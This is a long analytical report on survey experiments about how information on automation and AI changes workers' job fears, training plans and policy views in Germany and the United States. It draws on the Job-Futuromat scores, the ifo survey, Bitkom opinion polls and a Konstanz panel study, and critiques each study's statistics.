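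The argument about competitiveness may also apply less well to AI. A German car maker that installs robots before its rivals can win customers from them and hire more people, partly at the expense of workers abroad. If firms everywhere adopt the same AI tools at about the same time, none gains much advantage. Employment would then depend on whether lower prices lead people to buy more in total, and on whether the technology creates new tasks for people. Both may happen, but experience with robots is only limited evidence that they will.

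Economists disagree about how AI will affect the economy. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 prominent economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and AI policy, 38 people with a strong record in forecasting, and 401 members of the public. The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI would improve. They strongly favoured targeted help such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income.

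An accurate message for German workers in 2026 would have to say that industrial robots did not measurably reduce total employment, that AI has had little measurable overall effect on German jobs so far, and that economists disagree about what will happen next. This would probably reassure people less than the 2019 message did. It would also do little to ease fear about their own jobs, which even the simpler, more hopeful 2019 message did not significantly reduce.

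### Experiments that warn people instead

Most related experiments have given people bad news about automation. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist, told American workers in 2019 that automation threatened jobs. This convinced them that the threat was real but did not change their views on policy. K. Jeffrey used expert predictions of automation's effects in a 2021 experiment on support for redistribution. Arntz and colleagues infer from that work that people may want more redistribution when they see automation's effects as unfair. These results fit the 2019 survey quite well, in that facts about employment can change what people expect without changing what they want the government to do.

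Zhang and Anil Menon have since tried a similar approach with AI, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). In March 2024, they surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups each read a different expert forecast of when AI would be able to replace people in many professions (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group read no forecast.

Together, the forecasts modestly increased concern about losing jobs to technology, but people barely changed their estimates of when jobs would disappear or their views on retraining and basic income. Only the forecast for 2060 significantly raised worry on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found it more credible than a forecast of imminent disruption.

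The result may also be due to chance. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the survey could not reliably detect effects much below 0.11 standard deviations. The differences between the three dates could easily be noise. Menon and Zhang call American beliefs about automation "stubborn", but their results do not rule out shifts almost as large as the one Arntz and colleagues found.

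*Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI* (Aoki, Park and colleagues, 2025) found beliefs easier to change. The survey, run in May and June 2024, covered full-time employees in the United States and Japan in occupations that the researchers expected to be highly exposed to generative AI. One group read that a well-known study estimated generative AI could replace 14 percent of current jobs, and another read the same sentence with 47 percent. Respondents estimated the share of jobs that AI would replace before and after reading the figure, and people in both countries revised their estimates.

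People who have just seen a number tend to repeat something close to it, so this is weaker evidence of a change of mind than it seems. The 47 percent figure was also misleading. It came from Frey and Osborne's work, which predates generative AI and did not forecast how many jobs would disappear. Aoki and colleagues acknowledge that the word "replaced" may have made AI sound worse than the original estimates did.

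Japanese respondents who came to expect more job replacement became more willing to use generative AI at work and expected higher inflation. Americans, especially the more educated, expected weaker demand for labour in the short term, but they did not become more willing to use or learn the technology. Nobody has run this experiment on German employees, and the difference between the Japanese and American reactions is a good reason not to assume that Germans would react like either group.

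One German experiment measures what happens after people change their beliefs, though it concerns employers. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), told a random group of German tax advisers how much of the work in their field machines could do. The advisers had underestimated this, and those who revised their beliefs became 9.4 percentage points more likely to plan to adopt AI, but did not change their hiring plans. The researchers then matched the answers to job advertisements from April to August 2025 and found no effect on those either, with an estimated change of between −0.19 and +0.50 percentage points.

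A few months of job advertisements cannot rule out effects that appear later, once the advisers have bought the software and learned to use it. Still, employers who learn that machines can do more of their staff's work do not seem to stop recruiting straight away, so workers who fear immediate consequences may be too pessimistic about the timing.

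## Telling workers how automatable their own occupation is

Reading that automation has not reduced total employment barely changed what people expected for themselves, perhaps because the information wasn't about their own work. In *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) tested more personal information. In May and June 2022, they told a random half of 3,012 employed Germans what share of the core tasks in their own occupation machines could already do.

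The experiment was part of the ifo Education Survey, a yearly opinion survey by the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich. A polling company ran the survey online, with quotas for gender, age, federal state, education and employment status. Unskilled and semi-skilled workers made up only 6 percent of the sample, compared with 16 percent in the official employment statistics.

### How the Job-Futuromat scores an occupation

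The shares came from the Job-Futuromat, a website where anyone can look up an occupation and see how automatable it is. The IAB supplies the data, and IAB's *Frequently Asked Questions (F.A.Q.)* sets out the method. It starts from a Federal Employment Agency database that links about 8,000 tasks to about 4,000 occupations. For each task, three coders independently researched whether any computer or computer-controlled machine could do it fully automatically. The score is then

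automatability = (core tasks a machine could do ÷ all core tasks) × 100

Core tasks are those that define the occupation. Experts working for the agency identify them from training regulations and job advertisements. Making dough is a core task for a baker, but decorating cakes is not, so decorating doesn't count towards the baker's score.

iwd's *Mensch oder Maschine* (2019), an article from the employer-funded German Economic Institute, uses application developers as an example. By the Futuromat's reckoning, machines could do three of their nine main tasks, which gives a score of 33 percent.

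Every core task has the same weight in the score, however long it takes. The score is much too low for a developer who spends 60 percent of the week on those three tasks and much too high for one who spends 10 percent. Visitors to the website can correct for this with sliders that set how often they do each task. Lergetporer and his co-authors used the standard score.

A high score, like ZEW's estimate of jobs at high risk, is not a forecast. People may be cheaper, more flexible or better than the machine, or the law may forbid its use. Research for the IAB found that employment in highly automatable occupations tends to shrink or to grow more slowly, but some of these occupations are growing and short of skilled workers. The iwd article argues that the Futuromat's predictions fit the labour market badly, because new technology usually replaces single tasks and rarely whole occupations. The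 IAB would agree about the tasks, but it does not regard the scores as predictions.

### What each worker saw

Respondents chose their occupation from a list of more than 4,000. They estimated what percentage of its core tasks machines could do, and said how confident they were. They could click a button to see an example in which machines can do seven of a person's ten core tasks, so the answer is 70 percent.

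The treatment group then read their occupation's score, given in one sentence and a diagram. For example, administrative employees read that, according to a study, 100 percent of the core tasks in their occupation could already be automated, while social workers read that the figure was zero. The control group went straight to the next question.

The sentence left out that the score is not a forecast and that cost and quality often keep people in their jobs. Its message was therefore starker than the one on the Futuromat website.

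Everyone then estimated how much of their own job, rather than their occupation in general, machines could do. Next they responded to nine statements about their working future and answered questions about training and a few about policy. Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2022), in *The substitutability potential of jobs and workers’ labor-market expectations*, had publicly registered these questions before the survey began, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

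### Do workers underestimate how automatable their occupation is?

Most respondents underestimated how automatable their occupation was. Of the whole sample, 67.5 percent gave an estimate more than five points below the official score, 21.4 percent were more than five points above it, and 11.1 percent came within five points.

The errors were largest in highly automatable occupations, which Lergetporer and colleagues define as those with a score of 50 percent or more. In these occupations, the median belief was 30 percent and the median score was 75 percent. In the other occupations, the median belief was 20 percent and the median score was 25 percent.

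Part of this pattern arises because most workers guessed low whatever their occupation, while the scores spread fairly evenly from 0 to 100. The correlation between guess and score was only 0.2. If nearly everyone guesses about 25, people with a score of 25 look well informed and people with a score of 75 look badly wrong, although both groups know equally little. Workers in highly automatable occupations did not seem to be especially in denial about their prospects, and they were slightly less confident in their guesses than other workers.

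Whether the low guesses are mistakes depends on which estimate they are compared with. Arntz and colleagues considered similarly low answers in 2019 to be in line with research such as ZEW's estimate that 12 percent of jobs are at high risk. Lergetporer and colleagues used the Futuromat, on which the average score in their sample was 51 percent, and concluded that workers underestimate automation.

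An occupation's score can also be a poor guide to a particular job. In *Firm Training, Automation, and Wages*, Falck, Guo and colleagues (2024) used data on more than 90,000 workers in 37 countries to estimate automation risk from the tasks each person did. They found large differences between people in the same occupation, which occupation-level scores do not capture. The question in the German survey was about the occupation as a whole, so in principle respondents should have ignored what was particular to their own job, but many probably did not. In the control group, the average estimate for the respondent's own job was 27 percent, close to the typical guess for the occupation.

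People may also judge how automatable their job is by what they see at work. The Futuromat gives machine and container cleaners a score of 100 because the coders found machines that could do each core task. A cleaner whose employer has bought no such machine sees every day that a person still has to do the work.

The survey offers good evidence that workers underestimate what machines can technically do, but weaker evidence that they underestimate the danger to their own job. If anything, the registered wording of the question makes the technical misjudgement look worse, because it defined automatable tasks as those that machines could do "in the future", which should have produced higher guesses than a question about today.

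### What the score changed

The table compares the treatment group with the control group. The first three rows of the last two columns matter most, because beliefs have to change before other outcomes can. Bold effects are significant at the 5 percent level.

| Outcome | Control group average | Effect on everyone | Effect, score of 50 or more | Effect, score below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of own job that machines could do (%) | 26.8 | **+5.1** | **+12.9** | **−2.4** |
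| Labour-market concerns (standard deviations) | 0 | **+0.097** | **+0.159** | +0.041 |
| Expected change at work (standard deviations) | 0 | **+0.130** | **+0.160** | **+0.105** |
| Likelihood of further training (%) | 40.7 | **+2.3** | **+4.6** | −0.1 |
| Likelihood of retraining (%) | 27.1 | **+3.4** | **+5.2** | +1.5 |
| Share of pay they would give up during training (%) | 9.6 | **+1.3** | **+2.6** | −0.1 |

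Further training here means a course of at least 120 hours within two years, usually to improve skills for the current job. Retraining means learning a new occupation.

Workers in highly automatable occupations only partly adjusted their views when they learned their occupation's score, which averaged 77 percent. The control group thought machines could do 30 percent of their own job, and those who had read the score thought 43 percent. They moved less than a third of the way toward the score, either because they doubted the study or because they thought their own job differed from the average.

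The rise in concern was moderate. If 30 percent of workers were concerned to begin with, an increase of 0.097 standard deviations would raise the share to about 33 percent, and an increase of 0.159 would raise it to about 36 percent, using the same bell-curve assumption as for the 2019 message. If the score affected concern only by changing what people believed about their own job, each additional 10 points of perceived automatability raised concern by about 0.12 standard deviations.

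This is better evidence on whether knowledge causes worry than TU Darmstadt's finding that people who understand AI better are more afraid for their jobs, because people were chosen at random to learn their score. Learning the score raised concern among people for whom it was bad news. People with low scores slightly lowered their estimate of how automatable their own job was, but their concern hardly changed, perhaps because most had not been worried before.

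After Lergetporer and colleagues corrected for the number of outcomes tested, all the effects on workers in highly automatable occupations in the last five rows remained significant at the 5 percent level. The average effect on further training became borderline, with a p-value of 0.051, and the p-value for the average effect on pay rose to 0.079.

Workers in highly automatable occupations planned less further training than others, and the researchers report that the information closed 95.5 percent of this gap. This widely repeated figure, which also appears in the German summary *Informationsbereitstellung zur Automatisierbarkeit von Berufen erhöht Weiterbildungsbereitschaft* (Freundl, Lergetporer and colleagues, 2024), is much less certain than it looks. It comes from dividing an estimated difference in effects of 4.8 points by an estimated gap of 5.0 points. The 4.8 has a margin of error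 of about 4.2 points either way, so the data are compatible with anything from closing an eighth of the gap to overshooting it by most of its width. After correction for multiple tests, the difference in effects between the two groups was no longer significant. It's reasonable to think the information narrowed the gap, but nobody knows by how much.

### A threat, or a sign that the work will change?

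The two indices in the table combine respondents' ratings of nine statements on a five-step scale. The individual ratings are more informative. The effects below are for people in highly automatable occupations and are measured in steps on that scale. Significant effects are in bold.

| Statement | Control group agreeing (%) | Effect of the score |
|---|---|---|
| New technology will replace many of my tasks (concern) | 30.4 | **+0.25** |
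| My job will no longer exist in a few years | 18.4 | **+0.22** |
| I am concerned about my professional future | 30.1 | +0.12 |
| I have a low risk of becoming unemployed | 64.9 | +0.01 |
| I expect higher pay | 58.5 | +0.02 |
| I will have different tasks | 39.4 | **+0.25** |
| I will work a lot with computers or computer-controlled machines | 52.0 | **+0.20** |
| I will work fewer hours because machines take over some activities | 25.3 | **+0.18** |
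| I will do more demanding tasks | 53.6 | +0.07 |

An effect of 0.25 is what one would see if a quarter of respondents moved one step up the scale.

The score made respondents more likely to think that their job would disappear, but no more likely to think that they would become unemployed. These answers are consistent if respondents expect to find other work, perhaps with the same employer. Large German firms tend to move displaced workers to new tasks, which would also lead to this pattern. Saying only that the score "raised labour-market concerns" hides the difference between the two answers.

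Workers read the score as a threat to their present tasks and as a sign of change, but there's little indication that they read it as an opportunity. Lergetporer and colleagues conclude that workers recognised that technology can both displace labour and strengthen it. The first part is well supported, but the second seems generous. Respondents expected different tasks and more work with computers, but not more demanding tasks or better pay, which are what workers gain when technology makes their labour more valuable. The statement about shorter hours also describes machines taking work away.

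Expecting change is realistic, judging by the past. In a review, IAB (2026) found that routine tasks have declined considerably in many occupations over recent decades, and that analysing, planning or advising has often replaced them. Workers made this shift mostly within their occupation, and less by switching to another.

### What did not change

Learning the score barely changed respondents' views about training policy. In the control group, 62.5 percent supported compulsory training for everyone whose job is affected by structural change and digitalisation. The effect of the information was 1.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.3. (One sentence in the paper appears to report an effect on this question, but it is missing a "not", as the table makes clear.) The information also did not make respondents more likely to believe that training is a good way to keep up with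 structural change (76.7 percent already did) or that employees in Germany as a whole will need more of it (66.2 percent already did).

Telling people a fact about their own occupation changed their personal expectations but not their views about everyone else, the reverse of the 2019 experiment's result. Golin and Rauh, who ran a related American experiment discussed below, cite a 2022 study by Ladreit in which general information about automation changed people's beliefs about the economy but not about their own occupation. People seem to judge their own prospects separately from those of the wider economy.

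The German evidence for this is incomplete, though. The researchers did not ask about national unemployment after the message, so general concern in the strict sense might have risen undetected. Personal and general answers also differed less clearly than the summary suggests. People who had read their score were not significantly more likely to think that others in the same occupation would need more training (up 2.6 points, with a margin of 3.5). They were also no more likely to agree that they had a great need for training themselves, even though they rated their chances of taking a course higher.

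The same survey found the familiar pattern of people being more pessimistic about the country than about themselves. According to Lergetporer and colleagues, 53.8 percent of Germans thought structural change produced more losers than winners, while 26.6 percent counted themselves among the losers.

Requests for more information did not rise either. At the end of the survey, respondents could ask for details of training courses, funding and providers. In the control group 38.6 percent did so, and practically the same share did in the treatment group. The researchers infer that people do not feel uninformed about training. But this was the only point in the survey at which respondents could act on their new intentions, and it took only one click. Those who had just learned that machines could do most of their occupation's tasks were no more likely to ask.

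### Would workers act on what they said?

The stated likelihoods are too high to take literally. An average of 27 percent for retraining would mean that about 12 million workers in Germany learn a new occupation within two years. The 41 percent for further training is also hard to believe, since only 63 percent of respondents had ever taken part in any, and the average course inside a company, where most training happens, lasts 29 hours. Respondents probably used the scale to express interest, so an increase of two or three points means that interest grew, but it is weak evidence of how many more people would enrol.

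Workers also face practical obstacles to training. Some 45 percent said they could not afford it, 45 percent that their employer did not offer it, and 35 percent that they had no time. Respondents could agree with more than one of these statements. Nearly 40 percent did not want courses funded by the Federal Employment Agency. Seeing the score changed none of these responses, as one would expect, because knowing how automatable their occupation is does not help workers cover their living costs during a course.

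A field experiment suggests that telling workers about training does not necessarily lead them to enrol. Christine Dauth (not the Dauth of the robot study) and her co-authors mailed brochures to 10,000 randomly chosen German employees who were eligible for a subsidised training programme. The brochure explained why training matters and described the programme. Awareness of the programme more than doubled, but take-up did not change. Employees under 45 did take part in more unsubsidised training, so the brochure had some effect, though not the intended one. It did not tell employees how automatable their own jobs were. A more alarming letter might work better, but that is not a safe assumption.

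Workers who want to retrain may also choose their new occupation badly. In the control group, workers in highly automatable occupations said they would switch to ones with an average score of 49 percent. That is much lower than their own score but close to the average for all occupations in the sample, so they could have done about as well by picking at random. Workers who were shown their own score did not choose less automatable alternatives. Lergetporer and colleagues suggest that people know as little about other occupations' scores as they did about their own. A message meant to help workers would have to include scores for the jobs they might move to.

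There is also weak evidence that a very high score may discourage further training. In the control group, interest in further training rose with perceived automatability up to about 50 percent and then fell, while interest in retraining kept rising. Workers who think machines can do most of their occupation may see little point in getting better at it. This is only a correlation, but it would explain why the score had a somewhat larger effect on interest in retraining than in further training.

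### An American experiment with a different result

In March and April 2022, Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked 4,284 American workers and job seekers aged 24 to 54 how likely they were to lose their job, or not find one, because of automation, robots and AI within ten years. The average answer was 35 percent. Half the sample then read the average answer that people in the same occupation had given in a 2020 survey, and how their own estimate compared with it. The researchers attributed the figure to expert economists at Oxford for some of them and to people in similar jobs for the others, but the source made little difference.

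The figure came from other workers' guesses, and Golin and Rauh do not defend it as a measure of risk. They needed a number that would raise some people's estimates and lower others'. The split was almost even, with about 55 percent of the treated group reading a number higher than their own estimate.

The Americans did not change their plans to retrain or switch occupation. But among those who read a number at least 50 points above their own estimate, the intention to join or stay in a union rose by 9.3 percentage points and the preferred average income tax rate by 4 points. They also wanted a much larger universal basic income, though Golin and Rauh's statistical method for that answer gives too much weight to people who switch from wanting none to wanting some.

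The difference between the German and American results is unlikely to be chance. In the highly automatable German occupations, where workers' guesses were typically 45 points away from the score, interest in further training rose by roughly 0.15 standard deviations, judging from the published standard errors. The American estimates are precise enough to make an effect much above 0.1 standard deviations improbable for a gap of that size, although they combine retraining with switching occupation and joining a union.

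The most likely explanation is what workers were told. A worker who reads that machines can do three quarters of the tasks in an occupation can respond by learning the remaining quarter, or something new. One who reads that colleagues see a high chance of losing their jobs learns of a danger that taxes, benefits and unions can protect against. Germany's training subsidies may also make courses a more obvious response there, but neither experiment tested that.

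Learning how automatable their occupation is did not change Germans' policy views, but the survey covered only training. Among Americans, such information evidently changed views on taxes, benefits and unions. Whether it would do so among Germans is unknown.

In Golin and Rauh's control group, people who feared automation more were much more likely to plan to retrain. But when the researchers changed people's level of fear, their retraining plans did not change, so something else, such as a restless temperament or an insecure job, probably accounts for much of the link. Surveys without an experiment can therefore overstate how much fear leads people to retrain.

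### Scores from before ChatGPT

About five months before ChatGPT came out, the German respondents read scores that described the technology of 2019. The Futuromat now describes the technology of 2022, which also predates most workplace use of generative AI. According to IAB (2026), a report on Saxony-Anhalt and Thuringia, machines could until recently mainly do routine work, such as that of unskilled helpers, but AI increasingly affects the non-routine work of specialists and experts.

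In 2022, telling workers how automatable their occupation is increased interest in further training by 4.4 points among people without a university entrance qualification but not among those with one, largely because less educated workers tend to have more automatable occupations. Workers over 60 showed no reaction, although there were too few of them for a reliable estimate. With scores for the technology of 2026, many more graduates would receive bad news, so the mix of people who react could be different today.

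The 2022 message worked because its content was new to people, but translators and programmers who have used AI for three years have already seen what it can do. The same message might therefore surprise them less and have a smaller effect, even though the score in it would be higher.

Lergetporer and colleagues asked all their questions in a single survey of about 16 minutes and did not interview anyone again. Some of the increase in concern may have lasted only as long as the survey.

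## Whether views last over weeks and years

Researchers did not follow up with the German workers in either experiment, so there is no direct evidence of how long their new opinions lasted. The indirect evidence comes from polls that asked new people the same question each time, a study that interviewed the same employees twice, and Americans who answered some of the 2019 questions again after four weeks.

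### Opportunity or danger since 2017

The most useful German series on AI is Bitkom's question about whether people see AI more as an opportunity or more as a danger. The wording has barely changed, and every sample since 2020 has had about 1,000 people, many of whom do not work. The table gives the results in percent.

| Published | Opportunity | Danger | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 48 | not given | not given |
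| 2018 | 62 | 34 | not given |
| September 2020 | 68 | not given | 1,004 |
| February 2023 | 73 | 24 | 1,007 |
| November 2023 | 73 | 24 | 1,004 |
| May 2025 | 74 | 23 | 1,005 |
| April 2026 | 69 | 27 | 1,003 |

Most of the rise in the opportunity share came early. According to Bitkom's *Die Menschen wollen KI* (2020), 22 percent of people had never heard or read about AI in 2017, but only 5 percent in 2020. Some of the new optimists probably had no opinion in 2017 and leaned towards the more favourable answer once they had heard of AI. Achim Berg, then Bitkom's president, concluded that better-informed people see the opportunities. Later data fit this poorly, because Germans use AI far more in 2026 than in 2020, but the opportunity share is back where it was.

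### Did ChatGPT change people's minds?

If the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had alarmed people, the share who see AI as a danger should have jumped soon afterwards. Bitkom's *Drei Viertel sehen Künstliche Intelligenz als Chance* (2023), which appeared three months after the release, put the share who see it as an opportunity at 73 percent, 5 points higher than in 2020. There is no control group to show whether ChatGPT contributed to this rise, and the share had been growing at least as fast before the release, with a gain of 6 points between 2018 and 2020. The share who feared that machines would take away people's control over their own lives fell from 46 percent in 2020 to 35 percent in 2023.

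Bitkom's figures leave a gap of more than two years around ChatGPT's release. Much else happened in that time, including most of the pandemic, so the figures cannot isolate ChatGPT's effect. But they make it unlikely that its release caused a wave of alarm.

*Die digitale Spaltung der Gesellschaft*, from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation close to the CDU, also shows little change between surveys from 2021 and 2024. In both years, a little over a fifth of respondents reported fears about digitalisation, and 34 percent wanted more help from new technology in everyday life. The foundation suggests that many people do not consciously distinguish digitalisation from AI. If so, a new kind of AI might not change their answers much.

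The share of people who saw AI as an opportunity held steady after 2022, moving only from 73 to 74 percent, but fewer people held an unqualified opinion. In February 2023, 26 percent saw AI exclusively as an opportunity and 10 percent exclusively as a danger. Bitkom's *KI-Nutzung boomt* (2025) puts those shares at 20 and 5 percent. Together they fell from 36 to 25 percent, a drop larger than the margin of error of about 4 points. Two years of using chatbots seem to have left many people with a more mixed view.

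The share of people who thought AI was already noticeably changing society also rose, from 24 percent in 2020 to 28 percent in February 2023 and 32 percent in spring 2025, and then jumped to 42 percent in spring 2026. Any break in the German data comes in 2025 and 2026, when AI had spread through daily life, rather than when ChatGPT appeared.

### Was the fall from 74 to 69 percent real?

The opportunity share fell by 5 points between spring 2025 and spring 2026. To judge whether chance could have caused this, one first calculates the typical error of the difference between the two polls:

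√(0.74 × 0.26 / 1,005 + 0.69 × 0.31 / 1,003) ≈ 0.020

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of about 3.9 points, so the true fall was probably between 1 and 9 points. The fall is likely real but may be small.

Even this is slightly too confident, because the formula ignores weighting, which makes the results less precise. If weighting increased the variance by half, the margin would be 4.8 points, and the 5-point fall would only just exceed it. The rise in the danger share from 23 to 27 percent is even more doubtful, because its margin is 3.8 points before accounting for weighting.

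Other answers in the same surveys do not suggest a general turn against AI. The share worried that AI will get too much power rose by 5 points to 49 percent, but the share with no worries also rose, from 5 to 11 percent. The statistical evidence for that second increase is stronger than for the fall in the share seeing an opportunity. Opinion seems to have become somewhat more divided, with more people unconcerned and more people seeing a danger.

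IT Finanzmagazin's *Not-Aus-Schalter für alle KI-Systeme?* (2026) reports that only 56 percent of the 1,006 people in Bitkom's November survey saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk, down from 69 percent. The 13-point fall is larger than the margin of about 4 points, so chance cannot explain it, but the wording of the question also changed. This time it concerned AI's significance "for humanity", and the alternative to an opportunity was a risk instead of a danger. The survey also asked about human extinction and AI in the wrong hands, which may have led people to judge AI more harshly if those questions came first. The order of the questions is not known.

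Changing the subject of the question can easily move answers this far. In a 2020 Bitkom survey, 68 percent of respondents saw AI mainly as an opportunity, but 44 percent of all respondents saw mainly dangers when asked about AI at work.

Some of the fall may still be real. If the decline between 2025 and 2026 had continued at the same pace, the share would have been about 66 percent in November, leaving 10 points to be explained by the new wording and the events of the summer and autumn. Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, says that theoretical alarmism and numerous security incidents have destroyed a lot of trust. That is plausible, but the published results don't include people's reasons for their answers. Bitkom would have to ask its old question again to settle the matter. Until then, the 56 percent should not be added to the series.

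Changes in question wording can make such comparisons misleading. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) shows the share of AI users rising from 40 percent in 2024 to 68 percent in 2025, then falling to 58 percent in 2026. The fall probably reflects a change in the question, since AI was spreading quickly and, according to a note on the chart, the 2026 survey asked about regular use.

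### Fear for one's own job over the years

None of these series is about jobs, and no German survey appears to have asked workers the same question about automation and their own job both before and after ChatGPT's release.

The best starting point for views on AI is an August 2020 survey of 1,001 internet users, 602 of whom were employed (Došenović, Starke et al., 2020, *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*). Ten percent of the employed respondents were afraid of losing their job because of AI, and 68 percent were not. Among all respondents, 6 percent thought it likely that they would lose their job to AI within five years.

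The 6 percent and 10 percent figures probably describe the same people, since respondents who were not employees had no job to lose. Six percent of the full sample of 1,001 is 60 people, who would make up 10 percent of the 602 employees if they were all employed.

Comparing that 10 percent with later surveys gives opposite trends depending on the survey. Fear would have halved by April 2025, when WIdO found 5 percent, but doubled by a month later, when Kunze and colleagues found 20 percent. If the comparison starts with the 26 percent that Arntz and colleagues found in 2019, fear would have fallen sharply within 18 months and then recovered. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that erratically, and the differences between the surveys are larger than any plausible trend.

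Surveys of general concern are also hard to compare over time because they ask different questions. In August 2020, 20 percent of respondents in Došenović and colleagues' survey expected AI to lead to mass unemployment within five years. A month later, Bitkom reported that 65 percent feared AI would cost jobs. Both can be right, because people can fear job losses without expecting mass unemployment. Treating the two figures as a baseline and a follow-up would wrongly suggest a large change in opinion.

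Two surveys were each repeated a year later by the same pollster with much the same question, but only one found that concern had risen. In Bitkom's surveys, 22 percent of workers named losing their own job as a drawback of AI in both 2025 and 2026. TU Darmstadt's survey found more concern than a year earlier in every occupational group. Timing may explain the difference, since Bitkom's interviews ended in March and TU Darmstadt published its results in August. Bitkom could also have missed a rise of several points, because it surveyed about 550 workers each year, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points on the change.

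The German Socio-Economic Panel has asked members of the same households every year since 1984 how much they worry about the security of their job, but not whether machines are the reason. Worry also rises in recessions, so a rise since 2022 would be hard to attribute to AI.

### The same employees a year later

A national share does not show whether individuals keep their opinions. The Konstanz study is the best German source on this because its second wave surveyed people from the first again. The table shows the main changes in percent.

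| Answer | March 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI at work | 24 | 35 |
| Expects AI to affect own work rather negatively | 21 | 19 |
| Cannot judge how AI will affect own work | 34 | 31 |
| Office workers positive about AI at work | 39 | 43 |
| Office workers willing to train in AI | 43 | 54 |
| Production and manual workers willing to train in AI | 27 | 37 |

Employees' behaviour changed much more than their expectations. AI use rose by 11 points and willingness to train by roughly as much. The share with negative expectations fell by only 2 points and the share who could not judge by 3, both within the margin of error. If using AI quickly turned sceptics into enthusiasts, or the reverse, these shares should have changed more. Nearly a third of employees still could not judge how AI would affect their work, although more than a third were using it.

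The apparent doubling of job insecurity, from about 10 to about 20 percent, is much less informative because Kunze and colleagues changed the question between the waves. They think the new question explains most of the rise, and the pattern across groups supports this. AI use rose by 15 percentage points among office workers and only 4 among production workers, so a growing fear of AI should have raised insecurity mainly in offices. But insecurity rose by 12 points among office workers and 9 among production workers, and by similar amounts at every level of schooling, as one would expect if the new question had affected everyone's answers.

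Drop-out is another reason for caution. Only 1,024 of the original 2,019 participants completed the second questionnaire, and on average they were older and had been with their employers longer than the original group. The average age of the sample rose from 44.3 to 48.1 years in only 14 months, so the people who came back must have been about 47 in 2024, and those who did not about 41 or 42. The average time with the same employer rose from 11.9 to 14.1 years over the same period.

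When people drop out of a survey, the totals can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that in 2024, 23 percent of the employees who later dropped out had negative expectations, compared with 19 percent of those who returned in 2025 (both figures are invented). The 2024 average would be 21 percent. If everyone kept their opinion, the 2025 figure would be 19 percent, which matches the published change from 21 to 19. Comparing the 1,024 returning employees' answers across the two years would avoid this problem, but Kunze and colleagues do not make clear whether their 2024 percentages cover only these people or the whole first sample.

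The rise in AI use is safer. Older people use AI less, so losing younger participants would tend to hide part of an increase.

The published report also gives only totals for each wave, so readers cannot tell how many individuals changed their answer. If the 21 and 19 percent came from surveys of the same people, at least 2 percent of them must have switched, but as many as 40 percent could have. The share would be 40 percent if everyone with negative expectations in 2024 had dropped them and an entirely different group had acquired them.

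Even a full table of individual changes would include some response error. Suppose that 12.5 percent of employees really expect negative effects, that nobody ever changes their mind, and that everyone gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Each of two survey waves would then show 20 percent with negative expectations. But 18 percent of employees would give different answers between waves, and only 55 percent of those who were negative the first time would be negative the second time. Almost half of the pessimists would therefore seem to have changed their minds.

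A third interview would help to separate careless answers from real change. If the switching is only carelessness, a person's first and third answers should agree as often as the first and second. If people are really changing their minds, agreement should weaken as more time passes. Two waves of the Konstanz study have been published, which is too few for this test.

### Four weeks after reading the research

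The 2019 experiment comes closest to showing whether information has a lasting effect. Four weeks after the main survey, Arntz and colleagues sent their American respondents a short follow-up questionnaire, which 2,225 of them, about three quarters, completed. It repeated eight of the twelve automation questions word for word, including those on national unemployment, the respondent's own job and the effects on workers with different levels of schooling.

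The researchers found no conclusive evidence on whether reading that automation has not reduced total employment had a lasting effect on Americans' concern about unemployment. Those who read this did not return to their earlier level of concern, but something seems to have influenced the control group between the two surveys. The paper's main text does not say what it was. It may have been a television segment on jobs and automation by the comedian John Oliver, since the bibliography lists an American article about the segment from March 2019.

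An event like this distorts the comparison between the groups. Suppose that the message lowered concern by 0.15 standard deviations, and that the control group later became 0.10 less concerned for some other reason. The gap between the groups would shrink to 0.05, and the effect would appear to have faded by two thirds, even though the people who read the message had kept their new opinion. Conversely, if the message wore off completely but the television programme or other event reassured both groups equally, the people who read the message would seem to have kept an opinion that they had lost and regained.

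Views on which workers will suffer partly returned to their earlier level. This may be ordinary forgetting. But most of the original shifts in these views were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so some were probably due to chance, and chance results tend to shrink when measured again.

The follow-up was also too small to distinguish reliably between an effect that had lasted, one that had partly faded and one that had vanished. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 556 people, which gives a typical error of 0.060 standard deviations when comparing two groups. An effect that had stayed at 0.15 would be statistically significant about 70 percent of the time, but one that had faded by half, to 0.075, would be significant only about a quarter of the time.

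### What other experiments find about fading

Research on other subjects suggests that the effects of information on people's views usually fade in part. Arntz and colleagues cite a 2022 review of information experiments by Ingar Haaland and his co-authors, who found smaller effects in follow-up surveys than right after people read the information. They also cite work by the political scientist Alexander Coppock, and by James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson, in which the effects of information and of framing (presenting the same issue with a different emphasis) declined quickly.

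If half of the 2019 message's effect faded, the estimated fall of 6 points in the share who expect higher unemployment would shrink to 3. The immediate effect on Germans was probably smaller to begin with. People who read one reassuring text will also keep reading the news, much of which in 2026 is about AI replacing workers.

The automatability score in the 2022 ifo survey might have a more lasting effect. A worker may well remember that machines could do 75 percent of the tasks in their own occupation, and may think of it again whenever the employer buys new software. But the effect might also fade, since workers only partly believed the score even at the time, and both possibilities are guesses.

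No published study appears to have re-interviewed Germans after giving them information about automation, and the large sample required is probably part of the reason. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.075 standard deviations, researchers need about 2,800 people in each group at the follow-up. If a quarter of respondents drop out, as in the United States, they have to start with about 3,700 per group, or 7,400 in total to compare one message with a control group. The 2019 survey had 2,081 Germans in four groups.
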